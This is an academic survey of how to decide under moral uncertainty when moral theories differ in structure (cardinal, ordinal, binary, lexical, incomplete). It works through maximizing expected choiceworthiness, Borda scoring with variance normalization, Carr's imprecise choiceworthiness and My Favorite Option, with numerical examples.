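# Structural Diversity among Moral Theories as a Problem for Decisions under Moral Uncertainty

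## Moral uncertainty and the different structures of moral theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are true, as opposed to uncertainty about ordinary facts, such as whether a drug will cure a patient. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do and still not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Catholic theologians debated a version of the question of how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. Philosophers returned to it late in the twentieth, and the literature has grown steadily since Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), as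 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts.

In most proposals, an agent has a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, in each of several moral theories. Each theory evaluates the agent's options by their choiceworthiness, which is how strong the moral case for an option is according to that theory. An aggregation rule then combines these evaluations, weighted by credence, into one. The best-known rule, maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC), selects the option with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness. Suppose that a theory with credence .6 gives option A a value of 1 and option B a value of 0, while a theory with credence .4 gives A 0 and B 10. The average is .6 × 1 + .4 × 0 = .6 for A and .6 × 0 + .4 × 10 = 4 for B. MEC selects B, although the more probable theory favors A, because the difference in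 value between the options is much larger on the other theory.

MEC can even select an option that no theory ranks first. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) describes a doctor who has one vial of a drug, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare. Giving the whole vial to the human is worth 100 on the first view and 0 on the second; giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 and 200; splitting it is worth 99 and 199. The averages are 50, 100 and 149, so MEC selects splitting. Splitting is slightly worse than the best option on either view, but it seems to be the only choice that is not reckless.

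This arithmetic works only if every theory supplies amounts that one can multiply and add, and many moral views do not. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity in *Vive la Différence?* (2021). A theory's structure, in this sense, is the kind of information its assessments contain.

### Amounts, ranks and permissions

A cardinal theory determines how much better one option is than another. Most cardinal theories need only an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary but one gap can be twice as large as another. If a function CW represents such a theory, so does k·CW + c, for any positive k and any c. The version of utilitarianism that requires maximizing expected wellbeing has this structure, and how it ranks risky options determines the sizes of the gaps. If saving one person for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as an even chance of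 saving two others or nobody, then going from one life saved to two adds as much choiceworthiness as going from none to one. A ratio scale, like weight, also has a meaningful zero, so only multiplication by a positive k leaves the assessments unchanged. A utilitarian who measures total wellbeing from a world that contains none might hold such a theory. MEC does not require a meaningful zero, since adding a constant to all of one theory's values changes every option's average by the same amount.

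An ordinal theory ranks options but doesn't say how large the differences between them are. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is a plausible example. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but on Kant's view it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is the larger one. The numbers 1,000, 2 and 1 represent such a ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, because any strictly increasing transformation preserves all the information in it. MEC cannot be applied to an ordinal theory, because a place in a ranking is not a quantity that one can multiply by a probability.

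A binary theory only sorts options into permissible and impermissible. Tarsney mentions an extreme libertarianism on which morality consists entirely of absolute prohibitions, and all options that violate none of them are equally choiceworthy. MEC fails here too, because even if we assigned 1 to permissible options and 0 to impermissible ones, the size of the gap between them would be meaningless. Philosophers do not always agree on which structure a view has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Kantianism closer to the binary kind, since Kantians class acts as satisfying or violating the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality.

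### Lexical and infinite values

On a lexical theory, any difference in a higher value outranks every difference in a lower one. An absolutist about lying, for example, might hold that no number of rescued lives could justify a lie, but that saving more lives is better when the options involve equal lying. Such a theory gives each option a pair of values (x, y) and compares the second values only when the first are equal. Because a pair is not a single number, MEC cannot average it with a utilitarian total until someone decides where in the pair that total belongs.

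Where utilitarian value is placed can change what someone should do, as in a case that MacAskill and colleagues call Doug's Lie. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has credence .01 in absolutism, which gives lying the pair (–1, 10) and not lying (0, 0). The first place holds the absolutist's value of not lying, and the second holds the value of saving lives. If utilitarian value goes in the second place, the average for lying in the first place is –.01, and Doug must not lie, no matter how many people would die. If it goes in the first place, the rescue is worth 99 there, and lying comes out far ahead. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug divide his credence between these two versions of utilitarianism. Lying is then the better option as long as the version with utilitarian value in the first place has at least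 one ninety-ninth of the credence that absolutism has.

One might instead give a lie infinite disvalue. The average for lying is then .99 × 9.99 + .01 × (–∞), which is –∞, as it would be with any credence in absolutism above zero. Doug should presumably also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, in which case not lying averages –∞ too. An option's average is undefined if it has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong. Theories with infinite values can also differ in structure. A theory may add only +∞ and –∞ to the real numbers, or it may use the hyperreal or surreal numbers, which distinguish degrees of infinity.

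MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinities cause the same problem under uncertainty about ordinary facts, as when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and that the best solution there will probably work for morality too. They add that one could read absolutism as merely ordinal, which removes the infinity. The conviction that one must never lie can therefore enter the calculation as either an infinite value or a ranking, with different results. Commonsense morality is harder still to classify. Tarsney observes that it compares some things precisely, such as giving the same good to more or fewer people, and others only roughly, such as aesthetic values. It also includes constraints, like the ban on punishing the innocent, that do not behave as multiples of ordinary benefits and harms.

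### Infectious incomparability

A moral theory is incomplete if, for some pair of options, neither is better and they are not equally good. In mild forms, this is true of only some comparisons between values. For example, someone might think it better to become an outstanding clarinetist than a mediocre philosopher, but believe there is no fact of the matter about whether to become an excellent clarinetist or an excellent philosopher. In radical forms, no gain in one value can make up for a loss in another.

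Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires summing an option's credence-weighted choiceworthiness across theories, so if its choiceworthiness is undefined on one theory, the whole sum is undefined, however small the credence in that theory. MacAskill calls this infectious incomparability. On a radical theory with two values, an option's choiceworthiness is undefined if the option might promote one value and set back the other. Almost any act might do that, and hardly anyone can rule such theories out, so MEC would almost never yield a verdict. Nihilism is the extreme case, since it holds that no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other.

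The philosopher Jacob Ross argued that one may disregard nihilism because it gives no reasons to weigh against those of other theories. His argument relies on the principle that one should choose A over B if some theories in which one has credence favor A and none favor B. MacAskill objects that this principle can require cyclic choices. Suppose someone has credence in three theories: one ranks A above B, one ranks B above C, and one ranks C above A, with all other pairs incomparable. The principle then requires choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

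Another repair is to fill in a theory's gaps in every consistent way and accept a verdict only if every filling supports it. MacAskill and colleagues test this on an agent with credence .9999 in utilitarianism and .0001 in a theory on which different people's wellbeing is never comparable. The agent can save a hundred lives or spare another person a headache. One consistent filling gives preventing the headache a value of a trillion, which even at a credence of .0001 outweighs the value of a million that saving the lives has under utilitarianism. The fillings therefore disagree, and no verdict follows. MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each filled-in theory and utilitarianism to the same variance (average squared distance from the mean). No filling can then outweigh a credence of .9999 in utilitarianism, so the verdict is to save the lives.

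MacAskill had earlier proposed first settling what it is rational to choose given each theory's gaps, and only then combining the theories. Under nihilism every option is permissible, so a little credence in it no longer disturbs the choice between saving a billion people and letting them die. That case is easy because nothing opposes the utilitarian verdict. When a bare permission or prohibition from one theory conflicts with an amount of value from another, the agent still needs a way to weigh them, so the problem of structural diversity remains. A small credence in incomparability can also disrupt decisions outside moral uncertainty. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, points out that an investor faces the same problem if they give even the slightest credence to incomparable values being at stake in a purchase of shares.

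### The separate problem of comparing theories with one another

MEC faces an obstacle even when every theory is cardinal. In the opening example, B's 10 and A's 1 come from different theories, and nothing in either theory guarantees that the units match. Dividing all the less probable theory's values by ten doesn't change their relative sizes within that theory, but lowers B's average from 4 to .4 and reverses the choice. An intertheoretic comparison compares the size of a difference on one theory with its size on another, and the problem of intertheoretic comparisons is to find a basis for doing this. Tarsney imagines someone evenly divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, who can kill one person to save several. If the right threshold for killing were seven lives saved, it is hard to see why it would be seven rather than six or twelve.

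Moral theories can sometimes be compared through the content they share. An agent may be sure that pleasure has value and unsure only whether beauty does too. Suppose the pleasure-only theory has credence p, and both theories value pleasure to the same degree and on the same grounds. An option's credence-weighted average value is then its pleasure plus (1 – p) times its beauty, with beauty measured in units that the pluralist theory equates with units of pleasure. Tarsney calls a group of theories that share enough content for such calculations a comparability class, and concedes that these classes may be few and small.

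Structural diversity would remain a problem even if someone settled every exchange rate between theories. Suppose an agent has credence .5 in a cardinal theory that gives X 10, Y 6 and Z 0, and credence .5 in an ordinal theory that ranks Z above Y above X. Suppose also that the gap between the best and worst options counts as 10 on both theories. The ordinal theory still does not determine where Y falls between Z and X.

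| Option | Cardinal theory | Ordinal theory, Y set at 9 | Average | Ordinal theory, Y set at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Y comes first on one setting and last on the other, and nothing in the ranking favors either setting. In this sense, the problem of structural diversity comes before that of exchange rates, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, arises only once each theory already has a one-dimensional cardinal scale.

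### When two theories differ in structure

Not every formal difference between theories matters for decisions, so Tarsney defines structural difference in terms of aggregation rules. A rule *applies* to a theory if, in all or nearly all choices, it can take the theory's assessments as input and distinguish between the options. A rule is *sensitive* to a theory if no part of the information the theory supplies systematically goes unused. A rule *covers* a theory if it both applies to the theory and is sensitive to it. Two theories differ in structure, relative to a set of rules, if some rule in the set covers one but not the other.

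MEC covers interval-scale theories but does not apply to ordinal ones. My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible, applies to cardinal theories but is not sensitive to them, because it ignores how far an option falls short of the best. The definition refers to a set of rules because diversity is an obstacle only given the rules one finds plausible. Tarsney calls the definition "serviceable, though lamentably imprecise", and ratio-scale theories illustrate the imprecision. Their zero point never affects which option MEC selects, so on a strict reading MEC does not cover them, although MacAskill would treat them exactly like other cardinal theories.

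### Responses that avoid the problem

Some philosophers deny that an agent's moral beliefs affect what she ought to do. On this view, known as externalism, she should act on the true moral theory whatever she believes, so she has no need to combine the verdicts of different theories. Brian Weatherson, who defends externalism, argues that people who guide their actions by their beliefs about rightness make a fetish of rightness itself instead of caring about the things that matter morally. The main objection is that people do not know which theory is true and must decide somehow. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and is unsure whether animal welfare matters. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so Jane seems to go wrong in some sense if she orders the foie gras, even if animals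 turn out not to matter.

My Favorite Theory is the view that an agent should follow the single theory in which she has most credence. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues that, unlike its main rivals, this view yields consistent choices over time without intertheoretic comparisons. Critics reply that it ignores whether an act is gravely wrong according to theories that are only slightly less probable. They also object that if every variant of a view counts as a separate theory, an agent may have less than one percent credence in her favorite.

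Gustafsson (2022) gave up the view for another reason in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Suppose an agent has credence .5 in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise one to .6 and lower the other to .4, but not which. She will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory that has gained credence and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. My Favorite Theory requires the risky option in either case. But conditional on either theory being true, the argument will favor that theory with probability .6, so the plan of always taking the risky option has an expected value of .6 × 5 + .4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always taking the safe one. The agent can therefore see in advance that her plan is worse on both theories, without comparing value between them. Gustafsson extends this objection to My Favorite Option and to other rules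 that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

A variant, which Tarsney suggests without adopting it, tells the agent to act on the most probable class of mutually comparable theories. This weakens the objection about tiny credences, because the credences of comparable theories are now added together. If only theories with the same structure are comparable, the variant also never has to combine different structures. But it still ignores all theories outside the chosen class, however probable they are. Tarsney finds it more than a little ad hoc and knows of no one who defends it. Gustafsson adds that his argument also applies to this variant, provided that the theories in his example belong to different classes.

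One could also hold that rationality forbids any credence in theories that lack a privileged structure. The natural candidate is the structure given by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of conditions on preferences among risky options. Any theory that satisfies them ranks options as if by the average of a cardinal quantity. If the axioms are requirements of reason, ordinal and incomplete theories are ruled out, and MEC only has to handle cardinal ones. But decision theorists have disputed these axioms for decades, which Tarsney takes as evidence that doubting them is not in itself irrational.

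The last option lets the agent believe such theories but requires her to ignore them when she acts. No one's beliefs count as irrational on this view, but someone with credence .9 in an ordinal theory would have to act entirely on the remaining .1. Tarsney considers this less plausible than forbidding the belief, and again knows of no one who defends it.

Three further responses accept the diversity and try to combine the theories. Structural enrichment adds structure to sparse theories so that they can be combined with richer ones, for instance by turning an ordinal theory's ranks into numbers. Structural depletion uses only the structure that all theories share. Multi-stage aggregation combines similar theories first and then combines the results.

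## Giving numbers to theories that lack them

The best-developed version of structural enrichment is MacAskill's, which borrows from voting theory. It treats each moral theory like a voter whose vote counts in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The agent first converts each ordinal theory's ranking into Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it, so a theory that ranks A above B above C gives them 2, 0 and –2. She then applies variance normalization, which rescales these scores, and the values of any cardinal theories, so that every theory has the same variance. Finally, she applies MEC to the rescaled numbers.

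To rescale a theory, one subtracts its mean from each value and divides the result by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The scores 2, 0 and –2 have a mean of 0 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 4)/3, so their standard deviation is about 1.63 and the rescaled scores are 1.22, 0 and –1.22. A cardinal theory that gives A 20, B 10 and C 0 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 8.16, so rescaling gives the same three numbers. A theory on which the two gaps are equal therefore counts in the same way as a theory on which gaps have no size.

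The procedure gives a verdict in the earlier example of X, Y and Z, with credence .5 in each theory.

| Option | Cardinal theory | Rescaled | Borda score on ordinal theory | Rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1.14 | –2 | –1.22 | –.04 |
| Y | 6 | .16 | 0 | 0 | .08 |
| Z | 0 | –1.30 | 2 | 1.22 | –.04 |

Y comes first because Borda scoring places it midway between Z and X on the ordinal theory, so the result is only as well justified as that placement.

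### The case for the Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues support the rule with a case about a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. Ordering a retrial would make a riot much less likely. She has credence in three ordinal theories, which give the following Borda scores.

| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
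|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | .35 | 2 | 0 | –2 |
| Commonsense morality | .34 | –2 | 2 | 0 |
| A deontological theory | .31 | –2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | –.60 | .68 | –.08 |

The most probable theory ranks conviction first, and conviction is also the option most likely to be right, but theories with a combined credence of .65 rank it last. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which no theory ranks last.

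They also give a formal argument. A scoring rule awards points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. Among the commonly discussed voting rules, only scoring rules satisfy Updating Consistency, roughly the condition that raising credence in a theory should not count against the options it favors. Condorcet methods, which select any option that would win every one-on-one contest, violate it. The Borda rule is the only scoring rule that also satisfies Cancellation, which requires a tie among all options whenever, for every pair, the agent thinks each option equally likely to be the better one.

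Suppose an agent has credence .5 in the ranking A, B, C and .5 in its reverse. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, but a cautious agent might prefer B, which neither ranking puts last. MacAskill and colleagues answer that MEC is neutral about risk when theories supply amounts, so a rule for rankings should be neutral too. But this answer requires that moving from second place to first gains as much as moving from second to third loses, and an ordinal theory contains no such information.

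### Equal variance as "equal say"

Cardinal theories also need rescaling when nothing determines how their units compare. Lockhart proposed treating all theories' best options as equally good and all their worst options as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favors theories that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose Sophie has credence .01 in an absolute ban on lying and .99 in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people into lives of agony to saving ten billion lives. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. If both scales have the same length, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, and Sophie must not lie. Giving the theories equal variance instead shrinks the absolutist scale relative to the utilitarian one, because the absolutist theory's options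 lie far from their mean while most of the utilitarian theory's options lie close to theirs.

The aim is to give every theory "equal say", so that its influence depends only on the agent's credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments that equal variance achieves this, both based on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. One is geometric and treats the values that a theory gives to n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on the choice, so the distance to the nearest such theory is a natural measure of influence. For the values (20, 10, 0), the nearest uniform theory is (10, 10, 10), which is √200, or about 14.1, away. This distance is always the standard deviation multiplied by √n, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

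The other argument for variance normalization considers what happens when an agent's credence in one theory rises by a tiny amount. The increase will occasionally change her choice, and the new choice will be better by that theory's standards. If we know nothing yet about how she will divide her credence among theories, variance normalization is the only method that makes the expected improvement the same for every theory.

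One might object that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, and that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. MacAskill and colleagues accept this when theories are comparable, but argue that when they are not, picking a common unit in some other way arbitrarily favors one theory. If the unit gives average and total utilitarianism equal stakes in choices in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice about population, whereas average utilitarianism will determine almost every one if the stakes are equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

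For agents who believe in both ordinal and cardinal theories, MacAskill and colleagues "very tentatively" recommend the one-step procedure described above. The agent rescales cardinal theories that share a unit as a group, which preserves the comparisons between them. MacAskill and colleagues add that rescaled Borda scores do not measure choiceworthiness, and that to claim they did would be "to pretend that ordinal theories are really cardinal". The scores are only a means of reaching a decision. Giving theories equal say can justify the length of an ordinal theory's scale, but only the arguments for the Borda rule support the spacing of options along it.

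### Options that should make no difference

That spacing depends on which other options are available. Suppose an agent has credence .6 in a theory that ranks A above B and .4 in one that ranks B above A. A's average score is .6 – .4 = .2 and B's is –.2, so A wins. Then a third option, C, becomes available. The first theory ranks the options A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A.

| Option | Average Borda score |
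|---|---|
| A | .6 × 2 + .4 × (–2) = .4 |
| B | .6 × 0 + .4 × 2 = .8 |
| C | .6 × (–2) + .4 × 0 = –1.2 |

B now wins, although both theories rank C below B and neither has changed its ranking of A and B. Rescaling makes no difference, because both sets of scores have the same variance. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring 2018) treats this as a severe defect of the Borda rule in voting generally, arguing that the rule is implausibly sensitive to extra options that everyone ranks below some alternative, and to near-copies of existing options.

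In an election, the reversal has some justification. A voter who ranks C between B and A may dislike A more strongly than one who ranks A directly below B, and a ballot that only lists ranks doesn't record such differences. Maskin, in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, defends the Borda rule on related grounds. Kenneth Arrow's condition requires that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin weakens it just enough to let strength of preference matter, and shows that only the Borda rule satisfies both the weaker condition and several others that nearly all voting rules satisfy. But an ordinal moral theory has no strengths of preference, so Tarsney thinks that sensitivity to C's rank is plausible only if Borda scores stand in for hidden cardinal information.

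Adding a near-copy of an option can change which option wins, as in a case that MacAskill and colleagues discuss. A runaway train will kill five people unless an agent flips a switch, which would kill one person, or pushes a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism, with credence .4, ranks flipping the switch first and doing nothing last. Two Kantian theories, with credence .3 each, rank doing nothing first. Flipping the switch beats doing nothing by .5 to .4. But if the agent can flip the switch to the left or to the right, and these count as two options, doing nothing wins by .6 to .5.

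They solve this with a measure, which assigns each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. This removes the problem of splitting, but verdicts now depend on the sizes. In the example with A, B and C, if A and B are equally large, B wins only if C is more than half as large as either. Tarsney doubts that anyone can define such sizes in a principled way without "wildly implausible practical conclusions".

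### The million-option case

Variance normalization also makes the choice sensitive to whether a theory ranks the bad options or treats them as tied. Tarsney imagines someone who has credence in ten ordinal theories and must choose among a million options. All ten theories rank the same hundred options above the other 999,900. Nine rank these bad options without ties, while the tenth treats them all as equally bad. In the penultimate version of his paper, Tarsney concludes that the tenth theory's favorite option is certain to win, even if the agent has only one percent credence in that theory.

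His definition of the scores supports a weaker conclusion. The scores on each of the nine theories run from 999,999 to –999,999 in steps of two, with a standard deviation of about 577,350. If the tenth theory ranks the good options without ties, they score between 999,801 and 999,999, and every bad option scores –100. Because nearly all options share that one score, the standard deviation is only about 9,999.5. A difference of one place among the good options therefore counts about 58 times as much on the tenth theory as on any of the others, for the same credence.

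At one percent credence, one place in the tenth theory's ranking has a weight of .01 × 57.7, or about .58, compared with .99 for the other nine theories together when they agree. If the nine largely cancel one another out, the tenth theory determines the choice. But if all nine rank the good options in the reverse of the tenth theory's order, the option they rank highest wins.

A true guarantee requires much more credence. In the least favorable case for the tenth theory, the nine others rank its second choice first and its favorite last among the good options, 99 places lower. To prevail even then, the tenth theory needs a credence p for which 57.7p is greater than 99(1 – p), or about 63 percent. Tarsney's conclusion would hold if each theory's distinct ranks were numbered one point apart, since the tied options would then occupy a single rank just below the good ones, but the Borda rule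 does not number them that way. A fifty-eightfold advantage from ties among options that no one would choose is still a large distortion.

MacAskill and colleagues already accept a small effect of this kind. A theory that ranks A and B as tied, above C and D, which are also tied, gains some weight from rescaling relative to one that ranks all four without ties, and they think equal say requires this. But with cardinal theories the effect can be far larger than in the million-option case. Tarsney describes ten options, nine reasonable and one terrible. On five theories, the terrible option falls about ten times as far short of the best option as the second-worst does. On five others, it falls about ten billion times as far short. Rescaling shrinks the differences among the reasonable options almost to nothing on the latter five theories, so they have almost no influence on which reasonable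 option the agent picks. This happens merely because they rate the terrible option far lower, even though all ten theories rank it last.

A defender of the method can reply that one should score each option against all possible options, not just the available ones. An option's score then stays the same whatever else is available, so adding C cannot displace A as the top choice. Tarsney grants that sensitivity to other options is arguably harmless on this broad version. But the variance may then be undefined. On total utilitarianism, for example, one can always improve a world by adding happy people, so the variance is finite only if the sizes assigned to ever better options shrink fast enough. An agent would also have to know how her options compare with all possible ones.

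MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, which scores only the available options, both for this last reason and because they think it handles infectious incomparability better. They concede that under this version, removing a losing candidate from a hiring decision can change who gets the job. Philosophers usually reject such reversals because such changes seem to expose people to exploitation through a series of trades, or because they reward tactical voting. MacAskill and colleagues doubt the argument from exploitation and point out that moral theories cannot vote tactically. Neither answer explains why a losing candidate should matter to the choice between the others.

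### Invented information

Tarsney's more basic objection is that enrichment invents numbers, since nothing in an ordinal theory favors one set over another. He does not rely much on this charge of arbitrariness, because a defender can always offer some justification for a particular choice. He considers the Borda rule with equal variance the best-justified choice. Its technical difficulties therefore do more damage to the case for enrichment, because any other form would be less justified.

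Even a method that worked for rankings would solve only part of the problem. Tarsney sees no general principle that would extend it to theories with several dimensions of value, infinite values, intransitive rankings, or rankings that change with the available options. Each kind of theory might need its own method. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge having dealt with only a few of the possible combinations of structures.

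### Carr's imprecise choiceworthiness

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr (2021) distinguishes the easy problem of finding a common scale for cardinal theories from the hard problem of combining cardinal with ordinal theories. In her view, voting methods that use only rankings discard information that is important in cardinal theories, while assigning numbers to ranks adds gaps between options that are absent from ordinal theories. She represents a theory by a set of number assignments rather than a single one.

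She also doubts that purely ordinal theories are credible. Suppose someone can donate $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. An ordinal theory can rank these options in that order, but it cannot represent that donating $4,999 is only slightly worse than donating $5,000 and bombing the school is far worse than either. Carr finds this absurd and suggests that it might never be rational to give such a theory any credence. Borda scoring gives an equally strange result. It scores the options 2, 0 and –2, so the difference between donating $5,000 and donating $4,999 is as large as the difference between donating $4,999 and bombing a school. Carr thinks a credible theory is more likely to contain some information about the size of the gaps between options, though not enough to fix exact numbers.

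On Carr's approach, a theory contains a claim about choiceworthiness only if the claim is true on every assignment in the theory's set. For instance, one might fix the $5,000 donation at 1 and the bombing at 0, and let the $4,999 donation take any value from .99 up to, but not including, 1. Giving $4,999 is then slightly worse than giving $5,000 on every assignment, but how much worse varies. There is no exact value for the $4,999 donation, so the range does not express uncertainty about one. Carr compares it to the latitude of Chile, which is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. At one extreme, a precise cardinal theory has a single assignment, apart from changes of unit and zero point; at the other, a purely ordinal theory has every assignment that preserves its ranking.

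Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with such sets. One permits an option if it has the highest average on at least one assignment. A more cautious rule selects the option whose lowest average across assignments is highest. To use either rule under moral uncertainty, the agent must average across theories, so she needs to know which assignment of one theory goes with which assignment of another. Carr shows why this pairing matters with an example of two theories, each with credence .5 and each represented by two assignments, x and y.

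| Assignments paired | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| x with x | 4.5 | 1 |
| y with y | 0 | 2 |
| x with y | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y with x | 2 | 1.5 |

If the agent pairs x with x and y with y, B has the higher average in one of the two pairs and is permissible under the more lenient rule. If she pairs x with y and y with x, A has the higher average in both pairs, and B is impermissible. But it is hard to see what could make either set of pairs the correct one, because the ways of making an imprecise utilitarianism exact seem unrelated to the ways of making an imprecise Kantianism exact.

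An agent could avoid pairing by using only each option's highest and lowest values on each theory, but this loses some clear comparisons. Suppose someone is torn between a Taiwanese restaurant, worth 3 on one assignment and 1 on another, and an Indian restaurant, worth 1 and 3. A dollar off at the Taiwanese restaurant is clearly better than paying full price there, but it does not settle the choice between the two restaurants. Because the full-price Taiwanese restaurant and the Indian restaurant have the same highest and lowest values, a rule that uses only those values gives the same result when the discounted option is compared with either one.

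Allowing every pairing makes B permissible in the example above, but it ignores connections between theories. Suppose two theories value self-realization in the same imprecise way, and one of them also values happiness. An act that promotes both self-realization and happiness should count as more choiceworthy on the theory that includes happiness. But some pairings combine that theory's lowest value for self-realization with the other theory's highest, which can make the act count as less choiceworthy on the theory that includes happiness.

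Carr would allow some pairings and exclude others, but an agent may not know which ones to exclude, and a single extra pairing can make a forbidden act permissible. Carr therefore prefers a solution that does without complete theories. The agent divides her credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy her options are, and defines these hypotheses by comparison with one another. An act might be acceptable but nothing to applaud on one hypothesis, and monstrous on another. The agent stipulates how the hypotheses' values compare when she specifies which hypotheses she means. Carr describes the improvement as conceptual rather than technical, since someone who keeps the theories can do the same calculations.

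This solution generalizes a method from Carr's 2020 article "Normative Uncertainty without Theories". A reply, "Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons" (2022), argues that agents can put the method into practice, but that it does not remove the need to justify value comparisons, because that need is not specific to comparing theories. The objection seems to apply to imprecise values too. An agent may stipulate what "monstrous" means relative to "acceptable", but she still has to decide how much credence each hypothesis deserves, and a bare ranking gives her little basis for deciding.

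Carr concedes that her approach is extraordinarily permissive about purely ordinal theories. The numbers that can be assigned to these theories have no upper or lower bounds, so the cautious rule cannot be used with them. The rules that still work prohibit an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. In the earlier example, with credence .6 in a theory that ranks A over B and .4 in one that ranks B over A, both options are permissible. They remain so at .99 and .01, because some assignments make the gap between A and B on the less probable theory large enough to outweigh the gap on the other. Adding C changes nothing, but only because the rules favored neither A nor B to begin with. Carr replies that if such permissiveness seems wrong, either the decision rule is mistaken or the theories are not really ordinal, and she suspects that they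 often are not.

One could limit the permissiveness by rescaling every assignment to the same variance, as MacAskill and colleagues do when they fill the gaps in incomplete theories. With only A and B available, each ranking then allows only one assignment, and A wins. Once C is available, however, the theory that ranks A above B and B above C allows assignments that place B almost level with A, and B wins on some of these. It also allows assignments that place B almost level with C, and A wins on some of those. Both A and B are therefore permissible, so adding C, which both theories rank below B, has again affected the choice between A and B.

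## Using only what all theories supply

Structural depletion uses only the structure that all the moral theories share, so no one has to invent numbers for theories that lack them. A utilitarian total might be reduced to a place in a ranking, or to whether the act is permitted. Theories with little structure can then be used unchanged. The same rule can also handle theories with infinite values, several dimensions of value, or rankings that change with the available options. But the agent then ignores amounts of value even when her theories supply them.

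### What every theory has in common

The rule she can use depends on what all moral theories share. Tarsney sets out two hypotheses: Universal Binary Structure, on which the essential task of a moral theory is to sort the options in each choice into permissible and impermissible, and Universal Ordinal Structure, on which it is to rank them. Tarsney finds the binary hypothesis plausible because a moral theory has to guide action.

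Scalar utilitarianism ranks acts as better or worse but rejects the notions of obligation and permission. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that it still fits the hypothesis, because someone who was certain of this theory, and knew which option was best, would be irrational to choose anything else. In that thin sense, the theory permits only the best option. Incomplete theories also fit the hypothesis, since they presumably permit both options when neither is better.

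The two hypotheses overlap. A ranking of finitely many options yields a set of permissible ones if the top options count as permissible, and a binary theory yields a ranking with two levels. The hypotheses differ if a ranking must allow any number of levels, because a libertarianism made up of absolute prohibitions has only two. A ranking also does not always determine what is permissible. Satisficing utilitarianism ranks options exactly as ordinary utilitarianism does, but permits some that are not the best.

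### My Favorite Option

If theories share only a division of options into permissible and impermissible, the main candidate for a decision rule is My Favorite Option (MFO), which selects the option most likely to be permissible. An agent who has no other information has no reason to reject that option. Tarsney notes that the simple Borda rule, and even averaging, give the same result as MFO when permissions are the only inputs.

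MFO handles some cases that cause trouble for MEC. Under MFO, Doug should lie to save the ten lives, because no infinite or lexical value can outweigh his .99 credence in utilitarianism. Adding an exact copy of an option, or an option that every theory ranks below one already available, also never changes MFO's verdict, though it can change the Borda rule's.

But under MFO, it makes no difference how close an impermissible option comes to being the best. The doctor with one vial could split it between the human and the chimpanzees, which is one point worse than the best option on each theory. If each theory permits only its best option, splitting has no chance of being permissible. MFO then requires the doctor to give the whole vial to one side, even though either choice may be the worst one available.

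MFO can also be very demanding. If one option is permissible with probability .99 and another with probability .98, the agent must take the first. Tarsney mentions two looser rules. One permits any option whose probability of being permissible exceeds some threshold, and the other permits any option whose probability is close enough to the highest. Neither rule would permit the doctor to split the vial, since that option has zero probability of being permissible.

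MFO also relies on a comparison between theories, even though depletion adds no numbers to any theory's assessments. MFO gives a permission from a demanding theory, which permits few options, the same weight as a permission from a lax one.

### Contests between pairs of options

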